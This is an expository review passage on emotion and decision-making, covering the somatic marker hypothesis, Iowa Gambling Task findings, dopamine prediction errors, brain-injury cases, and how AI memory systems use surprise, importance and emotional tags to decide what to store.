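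Damasio's claim is also weaker than many summaries of the theory suggest. He writes that markers probably make decisions more accurate and efficient, but that people usually still need to reason to reach a final decision. He accepts that emotion can mislead, as when people fear flying more than driving. One of his vmPFC patients drove to the laboratory on icy roads and calmly reported that he had followed the proper procedures and that other drivers had skidded because they hadn't.

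If emotion sometimes misleads, losing some of it should sometimes improve decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, a study of 17 people with medial prefrontal damage, reports such a result. But vmPFC damage can also strengthen a bias. Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study in which vmPFC patients showed this pattern more strongly than other people.

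### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, a researcher in Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa, designed a game to reproduce the patients' real-life failures. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs or that the game will end after 100 cards, and may not take notes. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) gives the full schedule, which works out as follows.

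| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 each, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 each, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

A player who draws ten cards from deck A wins $1,000 and loses $1,250, while one who draws ten from deck C wins $500 and loses $250. On average, players lose $25 a card on the decks with larger wins and gain $25 a card on the decks with smaller wins.

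Healthy players in the Iowa studies sampled all four decks and at first leaned towards A and B. Within about 30 cards they began to prefer C and D, and most stayed with them. The vmPFC patients increasingly chose A and B. Halfway through, they had lost their money and had to borrow more. Elliot wanted to win and described himself as cautious. By the end he knew which decks were bad, yet when he played again some months later he made the same mistakes. Patients with large lesions outside the frontal lobes generally played normally, including a woman with severe language problems who complained throughout that she couldn't understand what was going on.

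The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. Patients and healthy players both responded after they won or lost money. As the game went on, healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew. The patients never developed it. In an earlier experiment, the patients had shown no skin response to disturbing pictures, although they responded normally to a sudden noise. Damasio took this to mean that the patients could still react to events but that the thought of a future loss no longer affected their bodies. He called the result "myopia for the future".

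The patients might instead have been indifferent to punishment, or too strongly attracted by reward. To test this, Bechara reversed the schedule so that every card carried a penalty and only some brought a reward. Damasio reports that Elliot and other patients then played much like healthy people, and he rejects the idea that they were insensitive to punishment. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports instead that the patients still favoured the bad decks. In the reversed game, the better decks have the larger immediate penalties, so people who care only about immediate outcomes should avoid those decks and lose. The patients' failure would therefore support Damasio's explanation better than the success he reports.

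### What healthy players know and prefer

In 1997 the Iowa group reported that healthy players showed skin responses before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks. This suggested that their bodies were responding to the bad decks before they consciously knew which ones were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this claim in 2004 by questioning players in more detail as they played. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review by Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), summarizes the objection that players generally knew consciously how the decks paid, though they did not always act on it. If players know which decks are better, their good choices don't require an unconscious signal.

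In a passage that Chiu and Lin quote, Maia and McClelland describe one of their players, who still thought well of deck B after 40 cards because its winnings were high. She went back to it and lost another $1,250. Her belief about the deck is enough to explain the mistake, so we need not suppose that a marker had failed.

Elliot's case is the best reply. He too knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, so knowledge alone did not lead him to choose well. Damasio had also left open whether players have a bodily response to a bad deck before or after they work out that it is bad. Maia and McClelland's evidence therefore undermines the claim that the bodily response comes first, but a marker could still help people act on what they know. However, their healthy players also sometimes failed to act on what they knew. Some gap between knowing and choosing is therefore normal, and only the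 size of Elliot's gap needs a special explanation.

The game may also measure foresight in healthy people less well than its designers assumed. Deck B loses money overall but wins on nine cards out of ten. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a count of 17 studies, in 13 of which participants chose deck B as often as the good deck D. Researchers usually score the game as the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B, which hides how often participants choose B.

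Chiu and Lin suspected that deck C was popular only because its losses are easy to miss, since a card that wins $50 and loses $50 breaks even. They changed the amounts so that five cards in ten from deck C produced a visible loss, while ten cards still gained $250. Forty-eight students played two games of 100 cards each. They preferred B and D, the decks with frequent wins, to A and C, and whether a deck made money in the long run had no significant effect. Their choices did not improve in the second game. A player who mostly stays with a deck after winning and leaves it after losing can look farsighted in the original game. This rule requires some response to wins and losses, but no prediction of the distant future.

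### How well skin responses predict choices

If somatic markers guide healthy people's choices, those with stronger responses before bad decks should choose better. Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues found this among 29 young adults in *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* (2019). The 15 whose skin responded more before bad decks than before good ones took, on average, 12 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones. The other 14 took, on average, about two fewer cards from the good decks than from the bad ones.

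A small study like this is weak evidence on its own. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier studies of healthy players in two meta-analyses. The first covered 15 studies with 1,147 participants and found a correlation of *r* = .22 between anticipatory skin response and performance (95% confidence interval .17 to .27). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so skin responses account for about 5% of the differences in how well people play.

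The second meta-analysis tested whether skin responses are larger before bad decks than before good ones, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Across eight studies, the effect was only *r* = .10. Two studies with 12 students each found very large effects of .73 and .77, while four others found no significant difference. This pattern suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with no effect were less likely to be published. Simonovic and colleagues estimated that 26 unpublished null results would be enough to make the effect non-significant.

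Even a reliable correlation would not show which way the causation runs. Players who have worked out that deck A is bad may sweat when they take a card from it because they expect a loss. Skin conductance also measures arousal rather than valence, so the response may reflect the prospect of a large win or a large loss, both of which the bad decks offer. In one study reviewed by Simonovic and colleagues, 32 postgraduates learned to choose well after about 40 cards without developing a distinctive skin response.

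Skin conductance also changes slowly, so it is hard to tell whether a response reflects the evaluation of a deck, the decision or the result. Some researchers therefore use scalp electrodes, which record brain activity within fractions of a second. They often use a version of the game in which the computer offers one deck at a time and the player can only play or pass. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe an experiment with 26 players in which a brain signal just before the response was larger when players passed than when they played, specifically for the bad decks. In another experiment, with 34 players, the difference went in opposite directions in people with high and low cognitive flexibility. Such recordings may eventually show when a warning arises, but a brain signal that precedes a good choice is evidence of a control signal and doesn't show that the body took part.

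### Choosing with less feedback from the body

A more direct test is to study the choices of people whose brains receive less information from the body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that adjust heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate. Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with this disease played the Iowa Gambling Task at least as well as healthy people. North and O'Carroll had found in 2001 that people with spinal injuries high in the neck also played normally, although the injury blocks much of the signalling between body and brain.

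Neither condition cuts the brain off from the body completely. The vagus nerve does not run through the spinal cord, so it still carries signals from the heart and gut after a spinal injury, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. Autonomic failure is the stronger test because it makes the body's reactions much weaker. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people can learn to avoid the bad decks without the full bodily response that healthy players show.

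These findings don't refute Damasio's hypothesis. When a person's body no longer reacts, the brain may simulate the reaction through the as-if loop, especially if the illness or injury came after decades of normal learning. Damasio described this loop in his 1994 book, before the findings, so he didn't invent it to explain them away, and it is plausible that brains take such shortcuts. But the loop makes the evidence lopsided, because supporters can count it in favour of the hypothesis when vmPFC patients lack skin responses and choose badly, yet say the loop made up for the missing responses when other people lack them and choose well.

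The as-if loop can be refuted only if researchers test it separately. It needs the somatosensory cortex, so damage there should impair choices even if the vmPFC is intact. Damasio says that damage on the right side can do this, but such patients also have major paralysis or disturbed sensation, so it is hard to know which loss affected their decisions. Simonovic and colleagues note that brain imaging studies found activity in several frontal regions and the insula during the game, but did not find the loops Damasio proposed.

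If the simulation can always replace the body, the hypothesis also changes from the claim that people need bodily responses to choose well to the claim that they need a particular pattern of brain activity, one that resembles the effect of a bodily response. That is still a substantive claim about humans, but it gives much less reason to think that a decision-maker must have a body.

### Reversal learning and value

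Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah proposed a different explanation of how vmPFC patients play. The patients may have trouble reversing a judgement they have already made. The first eight cards of deck B win $800 without a loss, while the first eight of deck D win $400. An attentive player will at first conclude that B is better, then have to reverse that judgement when the ninth card brings a $1,250 penalty. In 2003 Fellows and Farah tested this explanation with a simpler task, in which people learned which of two decks usually won before the decks swapped roles. The vmPFC patients had difficulty adjusting to the swap. In 2005 Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards of the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and vmPFC patients then played normally.

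This result is hard to reconcile with myopia for the future, because the patients chose the good decks in the rearranged game even though those decks still paid less on each card. It is easier to reconcile with the broader somatic marker hypothesis, since a defender could say that a marker is what makes a healthy player abandon deck B after a big loss.

But a failure to reverse can't be the whole problem. Schneider and Koenigs cite an experiment in which vmPFC patients had trouble learning which of two decks won more often, before anything had reversed. Any failure to reverse must also be specific to rewards, since Elliot switched rules easily in the card-sorting test.

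Schneider and Koenigs review many findings that point to a broader deficit in working out or keeping track of what things are worth. People with vmPFC damage are less consistent when they choose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people. Some prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but then choose Z over X. In one study, patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. These tasks involve no hidden penalties and little risk, so people don't need a gut feeling of danger to do them well. A person who can't keep track of what a deck is worth will also play the Iowa game badly, and will be slow to change their choices when its value changes.

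This makes it very hard to infer the role of emotion from the patients. Suppose the vmPFC estimates how good or bad each option is. The estimate may produce a bodily response, which then guides the choice, as Damasio proposes. Or it may guide the choice directly and produce the bodily response as a side effect. In both cases, damage to the vmPFC would abolish the skin response and impair the decisions, as in Sloman's example of the damaged car battery.

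Studying more patients with the same damage would not help, since both explanations predict the same results. Amygdala damage raises a similar difficulty. Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that people with this damage play badly and have no skin response even to wins and losses themselves, but these patients may also have lost the ability to learn what the decks are worth. Separating the explanations requires people with weak bodily responses but an intact vmPFC. People with pure autonomic failure come closest, and they choose well. Unless their brains are simulating the missing responses, this favours the view that the value estimate guides choices, rather than the bodily response.

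One could answer that an estimate of value is itself an emotion, if "emotion" means a control signal. The patients would then show that good decisions need emotion, but a chess program's score for a position would also count as an emotion.

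## Value signals, interrupts and the control of action

A person may be able to choose well by estimating what each option is worth, whether or not the body reacts. But to control its actions, an agent also has to start, put in enough effort, and stop when something more urgent comes up. Emotion seems to help people do all of this, and since the 1960s researchers have tried to describe how in terms that would also apply to a machine.

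### Simon's interrupt system

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that computer programs did not think as people do. He wrote that human thinking is never entirely free of emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once, while most programs of the time pursued a single goal. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, accepted this description, and in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) he set out to address these differences.

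Simon assumed that the mind can do only a few things at a time. Such a mind can still serve many goals by queuing them, as when a mildly hungry person finishes a letter before looking for food. It can also combine several demands in one goal, as when a gentleman who dresses for dinner satisfies both his hunger and his sense of etiquette. It needs rules for when to leave one goal for the next. It could do so when it has reached the goal or come close enough, when it has spent too long, or when everything it tried has failed. Simon argued that none of this requires a special mechanism for emotion.

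A queue works badly when something cannot wait. A hiker who finishes planning the afternoon's route before responding to a bear could be killed. Simon concluded that a mind with urgent needs must have an interrupt system, a process that watches for urgent conditions more or less continuously while other work goes on and can set that work aside to start something else. He listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that provoke anxiety.

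Simon proposed that much of what we call emotion in people is this system at work. A loud noise replaces the current goal with a new one, arouses the body and produces a feeling. He focused on the first effect and largely ignored the other two. He thought the change in the brain causes the bodily arousal, not the reverse, partly because animals still behave emotionally after losing many of the nerve connections between the brain and the internal organs.

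The theory explains why emotion tends to fade with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, but with practice learns to do both and is rarely alarmed. The theory also explains how emotion can be harmful. If an alarm is intense and doesn't stop, it can keep interrupting the response meant to deal with its cause.

Simon's argument about interrupts is convincing, but it doesn't show that an interrupt has to be an emotion. One of his own examples is EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and could break off its work when a new syllable appeared, which nobody would call an emotional response. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* makes the stronger claim that no agent, living or artificial, can work out by brute computation which goals to pursue in which order, and that an emotional control system evolved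 to solve this problem. The first part is plausible, but queues, time limits and interrupts can also divide up time with little computation, and ordinary computers use all three.

Simon also thought that motivation affects learning only by directing attention. But in experiments, arousal after a lesson strengthened the memory of it, which suggests that motivation can also affect learning in another way.

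### Reward, value and prediction error

An interrupt system needs some way of telling what is worth an interruption. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, offers a simple measure. The *reward*, *r*, is the immediate payoff of a step. The *value* of a state, *V*(*s*), is an estimate of all the reward that will follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written *γ* (gamma), sets how much less. When the agent moves from a state *s* to the next state *s*′, it can check its earlier estimate against what it now knows:

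*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The result, *δ* (delta), is the *prediction error*. It is positive if things turned out better than the agent estimated and negative if they turned out worse. The agent then corrects *V*(*s*) by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 10 points, which ends the trial. Let *γ* be 0.9, each correction be half the error, and all values start at zero.

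| Step | *δ* on the first trial | *δ* on the second trial | *δ* after many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light to tone | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Tone to juice | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the value of the tone rises from 0 to 5. On the second trial the light gains value too, because the tone that follows it already has value, even though juice has never come directly after the light. The values eventually settle at 10 for the tone and 9 for the light, and the juice no longer causes any error. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The positive error now occurs at the light instead of the juice. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1.

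A system that has learned values still needs a way to choose actions. *Tamping Ramping* describes the *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the system (the critic) learns the values and another (the actor) learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. Both learn from the same error. Suppose the monkey has to press a lever after the tone to get the juice. If it presses and the error is +5, the critic's value for the tone rises and the actor becomes more likely to press next time.

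The brain may divide the work in a similar way. *Safety out of control* links the critic to the lower (ventral) part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, and more tentatively links the actor to the upper (dorsal) part. In a brain-imaging study, *Dissociable responses to punishment in distinct striatal regions during reversal learning*, a ventral region responded to both unexpected rewards and unexpected punishments, while dorsal regions responded only to the rewards. This shows that the two parts do different jobs, but it doesn't show that they run this algorithm.

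### Dopamine and prediction error

The evidence that the brain computes something like *δ* is much better. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the formula with recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The errors in the juice example follow the same pattern.

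Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. A rat that has learned that one cue predicts food will learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers briefly inhibited the neurons and produced the same effects as a disappointment.

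But dopamine does more than signal errors about reward. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and many do not follow the formula at all. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was associated with reward. Dopamine release also tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues. If that is right, part of the signal marks an event as unexpected without marking it as good or bad, and so resembles an emotion even less than *δ* does.

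### What emotion and mood add to value

Reward, value, emotion and mood often change together, which makes them easy to confuse. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* separates some of them with the example of a person who has eaten too much. Food is still something people find rewarding, but this person is less motivated to get more and enjoys it less.

For the hiker, a handful of berries is a reward, and a path that usually leads to berries has a high value. Fear of the bear involves more than a low value, which is only a single number. A bear and an insult might both have a value of −8, but fear prepares the hiker to retreat, while anger might prepare them to reply sharply. Both emotions also change attention, the body and the current goal all at once, which saves time when the hiker has to act quickly.

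The hiker, in a low mood after a bad morning, may expect trouble at every bend, even those unrelated to what went wrong. A learning program could do something similar by averaging its recent prediction errors and using the average to raise or lower all its estimates. This adjustment might be useful where bad events come in clusters, but the program could learn and choose without it.

### When people can act but do not start

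If value signals drive action, people who lose them should stop doing things they can still do. Something like this happens after certain brain injuries. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes a spectrum of such conditions. In apathy, people do less of their own accord and care less about it. In akinetic mutism, at the severe end, they hardly move or speak, although they are awake and not paralysed.

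Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied KD, a 41-year-old man. Small strokes on both sides of his brain had damaged the globus pallidus, through which the striatum sends much of its output. KD had normal strength, coordination and intelligence and was not depressed, but he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

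The researchers measured KD's response to reward with eye movements. In one task, a light turned from red to amber to green, and participants earned more the sooner they looked at a target after it turned green. Moving too early cost 10 pence. To earn a lot, they had to anticipate the green light and risk the fine. Healthy men moved early on 42% of trials, but KD on only 8%. In a second task, only targets on one side earned money. Healthy people looked towards that side about 13 milliseconds faster than towards the other, while KD was equally fast on both.

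An hour after one dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD moved his eyes 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. His early movements on the first task rose to 43% by the end of the session. The preference for the rewarded side disappeared when he stopped taking the drug for four weeks and returned when he took ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors directly. On ropinirole he became more talkative and found a job. KD was a single patient, and the study did not test him on a placebo, but practice cannot easily explain an effect that disappeared and came back. Parkinson's disease, a more common illness that destroys dopamine neurons, also provides some support. Many people with it become apathetic, and *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* reports that these patients are less willing to make an effort, especially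 for small rewards.

KD may have stopped acting for reasons other than a loss of emotion, because apathy can have several causes. Palmisano and colleagues describe a classification by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois in which one form of apathy involves a broken link between emotion and behaviour, another a difficulty in making plans, and a third a failure to activate thoughts and actions. Palmisano and colleagues also cite a study in which people with damage to the side of the frontal lobes could still feel and report negative emotions, but were more apathetic than people with damage nearer the middle.

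People with the third form, often called auto-activation deficit, can do a lot if somebody prompts them. In *Disconnecting force from money*, 13 such patients squeezed a grip, sometimes as hard as the experimenter asked and sometimes to win different sums of money. They followed the instructions as well as 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. Their skin also responded to the sums in the same way, but only the Parkinson's group squeezed harder for more money. A comparison with healthy people would have been more informative, since Parkinson's disease itself affects motivation.

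*How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) found that healthy people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report how much was at stake. Together, the two experiments suggest that a bodily reaction to a reward is not enough to produce effort, and that a larger reward can increase effort without the person consciously knowing its size.

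Akinetic mutism is an extreme case. Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues (2024), in *Deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus restores arousal and motivation*, treated a man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen when he choked. Eight years later he followed people with his eyes and occasionally obeyed a command after a delay, but he did not speak, eat or move of his own accord. Within 20 minutes of taking zolpidem, normally a sleeping pill, he talked, fed himself and sometimes walked with support, and he was cheerful and interested in the people around him. He relapsed after about two hours, and when he had taken the drug for about five days in a row, it stopped working for a few weeks. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, also temporarily restored communication, walking and eating.

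He had evidently kept the ability to act for years without using it. It is less clear what had been missing, because the drug and the stimulation also made him more awake. A cue can sometimes trigger an action in such patients without any treatment. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* mentions the "telephone effect", in which a patient who does not otherwise start speaking answers a ringing phone.

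These patients are a poor model for a dangerous machine. They became passive because they lost the signals that start action, and a system with no such signals would not pursue any goal, harmful or not.

### When emotion gets in the way

Signals that drive action can also drive the wrong action. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts something good or bad, while in *instrumental* learning it learns which of its actions bring the result about. *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* describes how Pavlovian learning can affect instrumental actions. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press more when it hears a tone that used to come before food, even if the tone makes no difference to whether pressing works.

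These biases usually help, because approaching signs of food and retreating from signs of danger is sensible most of the time. They do harm when the situation calls for the opposite. To stand still in front of the bear, the hiker has to override an urge to run that arises regardless of what running would lead to.

Watching for danger may also weaken working memory when there is no danger. Morgan, Terburg and colleagues (2012), in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage*, tested three women with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that had damaged the basolateral amygdala on both sides and left the rest of the amygdala working. The women heard lists of digits and repeated them in order. All three repeated both seven-digit lists correctly, but only two of ten healthy women of similar age and education did.

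Morgan and colleagues reject the explanation that the patients did better because they were less nervous, since the two groups reported similar stress and tension during the task and similar anxiety in general. The digits weren't emotional either. The researchers suggest that the basolateral amygdala constantly scans for anything important and competes with the frontal cortex for attention, even when nothing is happening. One would expect Simon's watching process to draw attention from other tasks in much the same way. But the study had only three patients, and repeating digits is a narrow test of working memory. The two older women had also outperformed their controls in 2003, but the youngest had not. Other people with the disease, who had more extensive damage, have shown normal working memory.

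The basolateral amygdala also affects caution. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior*, Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017) studied 40-year-old identical twins in whom the same disease had damaged most of the amygdala. The twins played a computer game, collecting tokens worth real money while a predator slept in one corner of the screen. If it woke and caught them, they lost all their tokens from that round. They were safe in the opposite corner. The colour of the frame showed whether the predator was unlikely, fairly likely or very likely to wake, and players had to learn what each colour meant.

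Players have more to lose as they accumulate tokens during a round. The 17 healthy women in the study responded by spending more time near the safe corner, but the twins adjusted much less. The twins had noticed the danger, since their estimates of how likely each predator was to wake did not differ reliably from those of the other women. They also kept about as many tokens, because in this game the extra tokens they collected roughly made up for those they lost by taking more risk.

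Twins share their genes and much of their history, so they are not fully independent cases. A score that combined all the measures of caution also narrowly missed statistical significance. The study's drug trial, which was randomized and double-blind with 59 people, provides stronger evidence. One milligram of the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam reduced caution in a similar way without signs of drowsiness. In an earlier study, people with damage to the hippocampus played like the twins, so caution does not depend on the amygdala alone.

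The signal that the twins lacked seems to make people more cautious as the stakes rise. Whether that helps depends on how much they lose if caught. If the predator had taken all the money from every round, the twins would probably have done worse than the others.

### Which kind of emotion action needs

The second premise of the argument about AI is most convincing if "emotion" means a control signal. People need some signal of what is worth doing to start and keep going, and they need interrupts to respond in time. The premise is weaker if "emotion" means a bodily response, because the patients with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder for larger sums, although their skin responded to the money much as it did in the comparison group. Nobody in these experiments lacked feelings altogether, so the results cannot show that action would continue unchanged without them, but they do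 show that feelings can remain while initiative disappears.

This reading faces the problem Sloman raised about definitions. If a value estimate or an interrupt counts as an emotion, then even EPAM had one, and the third premise, that AI systems have no emotions, is false. If only fuller states such as fear count, the second premise is too strong, because an agent can learn, choose and stop without them. Anyone defending both premises would have to identify a signal that people need, that machines lack, and that does something a value estimate can't.

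Concern for others is the obvious candidate, but none of these experiments tested it. KD neglected his own affairs, and the twins risked only their own tokens.

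## How AI systems decide what to store and what to do

Emotional arousal helps the brain select which events to remember, and AI systems face a similar problem. A program that learns from millions of events can't study them all equally, and a chatbot that has talked to someone for months can't reread every conversation before each reply. Engineers mostly deal with this by scoring each event by how surprising, useful or important it is.

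### Replaying surprising events

Around 2015, a leading kind of game-playing program learned from a store of its last million *transitions*. Each transition recorded a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The program drew transitions at random, so it studied routine moments as often as turning points. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made it favour the most surprising transitions, those with a large prediction error. The chance of drawing transition *i* is

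*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^*α* / Σₖ *p*ₖ^*α*

Here *p*ᵢ is the transition's priority. In the simplest version, it is the size of the transition's latest prediction error plus a tiny constant, which keeps every transition's chance above zero. The exponent *α* sets how strongly the program favours large errors. For three transitions with errors of 4, 2 and 1, ignoring the constant, the chances are as follows.

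| Error | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 45% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 23% | 33% |

With *α* = 1, the first figure is 4 divided by 4 + 2 + 1. Setting *α* = 0.5 replaces the errors with their square roots (2, 1.41 and 1), which brings the chances closer together.

Replaying rare events often could make the program treat them as common, much as someone who keeps thinking about a plane crash may overestimate the risk of flying. The method corrects for this by giving less weight to each replay of a frequently drawn transition. With *α* = 1 and full correction, the program replays the transition with an error of 4 four times as often as the one with an error of 1, but each replay counts a quarter as much.

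On 49 Atari video games, prioritized replay raised the program's median score from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. It also improved a stronger program, which then learned about twice as fast.

The formula uses the size of the error and ignores its sign, so a pleasant surprise counts as much as an unpleasant one. In this respect the priority resembles arousal more than valence. But it doesn't determine what gets stored, because the program stores every transition and discards the oldest. It can also give high priority to noise. A reward that depends on a coin toss will always be surprising, so the program may keep replaying it although there is nothing more to learn.

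### Surprise as a language model reads

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, normally work only with the text in their context window, which has a limited length. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a long-term memory in the form of a small neural network that keeps changing as the model reads. At each token (a word or part of a word), the memory changes according to two equations:

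*S*ₜ = *ηS*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*M* is the memory and *x*ₜ is the new token. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the memory predicts the information associated with that token. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, gives the change that would increase the loss fastest, so the memory changes in the opposite direction. A large gradient means the token was surprising, so the memory changes a lot. The term *ηS*ₜ₋₁ carries over some of the earlier surprise, while *α*, which is unrelated to the *α* in the replay formula, sets how much the memory forgets. If *η* is 0.5, a surprising token that changes the memory by 8 units at first will add another 4 at the next token, then 2, and so on, ignoring forgetting.

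Behrouz and colleagues included the carried-over term because important information may follow a surprising moment without being surprising itself. But the term prolongs the effect of the surprising moment rather than strengthening the storage of what comes next. It also doesn't strengthen the storage of what came before, as arousal can in people.

The researchers found that their design could pick out a planted fact from more than two million tokens of text more accurately than rival designs. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (*Titans Revisited*, 2025) rebuilt it from the published description and got more modest results. When they used it to recommend films, they scored how high the right film appeared in the list. Adding the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established system scored 0.45.

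Surprise is also an imperfect guide to what matters. A random string of digits is harder to predict than the sentence "My daughter is allergic to peanuts", but a helpful assistant should remember the allergy. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) names its "amygdaloid salience gate" after a part of the brain, but the name doesn't solve this problem. The gate strengthens storage according to the size of a list of numbers that the system retrieves from memory, and nothing in that calculation represents a threat or a loss.

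### Scores for importance and usefulness

Another approach is to have a language model judge what matters. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose inhabitants ran on a version of ChatGPT. The system saved every observation as a sentence and asked the model to rate its "likely poignancy" from 1 (such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Cleaning a room scored 2, and asking a crush out on a date scored 8.

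When a character had to act, the system scored each memory by adding up its importance, its relevance to the situation, and how recently the character had retrieved it. A memory of an old break-up could therefore score higher than one of this morning's breakfast. Once the importance of recent events added up to more than 150, the character also "reflected", meaning the model drew general conclusions from those events and stored the conclusions as new memories.

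The model could give that event an 8 without having a crush itself because it had learned from human writing which events people find moving. The score therefore relied on human emotion indirectly. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that most memory systems of this kind still use the same three-part score.

Some newer systems measure usefulness instead. After each answer, *MEMOIR* (2026) updates the importance of the memories it retrieved based on whether the answer used them. It also periodically merges related memories and retires outdated ones, in a step modelled on sleep. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) describes agents that learn when to add, update or delete a memory by being rewarded when their later answers are accurate. Such agents consistently outperform systems with fixed rules on tests of long conversations.

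*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) borrows six mechanisms from research on human memory, including consolidation during sleep and forgetting through interference. Emotion is not one of them. On a record of 13,000 software issues, removing duplicates shrank the memory store by 58% and made what remained more relevant.

### Whether an emotional tag helps

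Other systems attach something like the affective tag that Borotschnig proposed. Such a tag has a use, at least in chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support. *ENPMR-Bench* (2026) shows that searching for memories with a similar meaning often misses those that matter emotionally. In *MemEmo*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested five memory systems on extracting, updating and using emotional information, and none scored above 45% overall.

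Testing a whole system makes it hard to tell how much the tags contribute. *ETAMem* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores emotions, attitudes and preferences in a separate branch of memory. On two benchmarks, the system was 12.5% and 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than the best earlier systems. But it improved most on questions that involve several facts or depend on dates, which a branch for emotions does not obviously explain.

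*ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion chatbot that moves the summary of a conversation into long-term memory if the summary is important enough or the conversation had an emotional peak. Another language model rated the chatbot's replies 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence than replies based on the full, unorganized history. However, Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, did about as well on the main test, which measured whether replies followed the user's preferred style. A separate module that tracked emotional states over time brought no measurable gain on any of five measures. The benefit may therefore come mostly from organizing the history.

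In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tagging memories with their emotional salience. They wrote three scenarios, such as a colleague taking credit for an idea, and marked ten memories in each as critical to the conflict. One version of their agent retrieved the ten emotional memories closest in meaning to the situation. Another shortlisted 30 and kept the ten with the highest emotional salience. The second version found 9.3 of the critical memories on average, compared with 5 for the first. This gap is unsurprising because the critical memories were about things like guilt, fear and broken trust, which a ranking by emotional salience should find. Five people who didn't know which version had produced which reply rated the two versions' replies 4.76 and 4.62 out of 5 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

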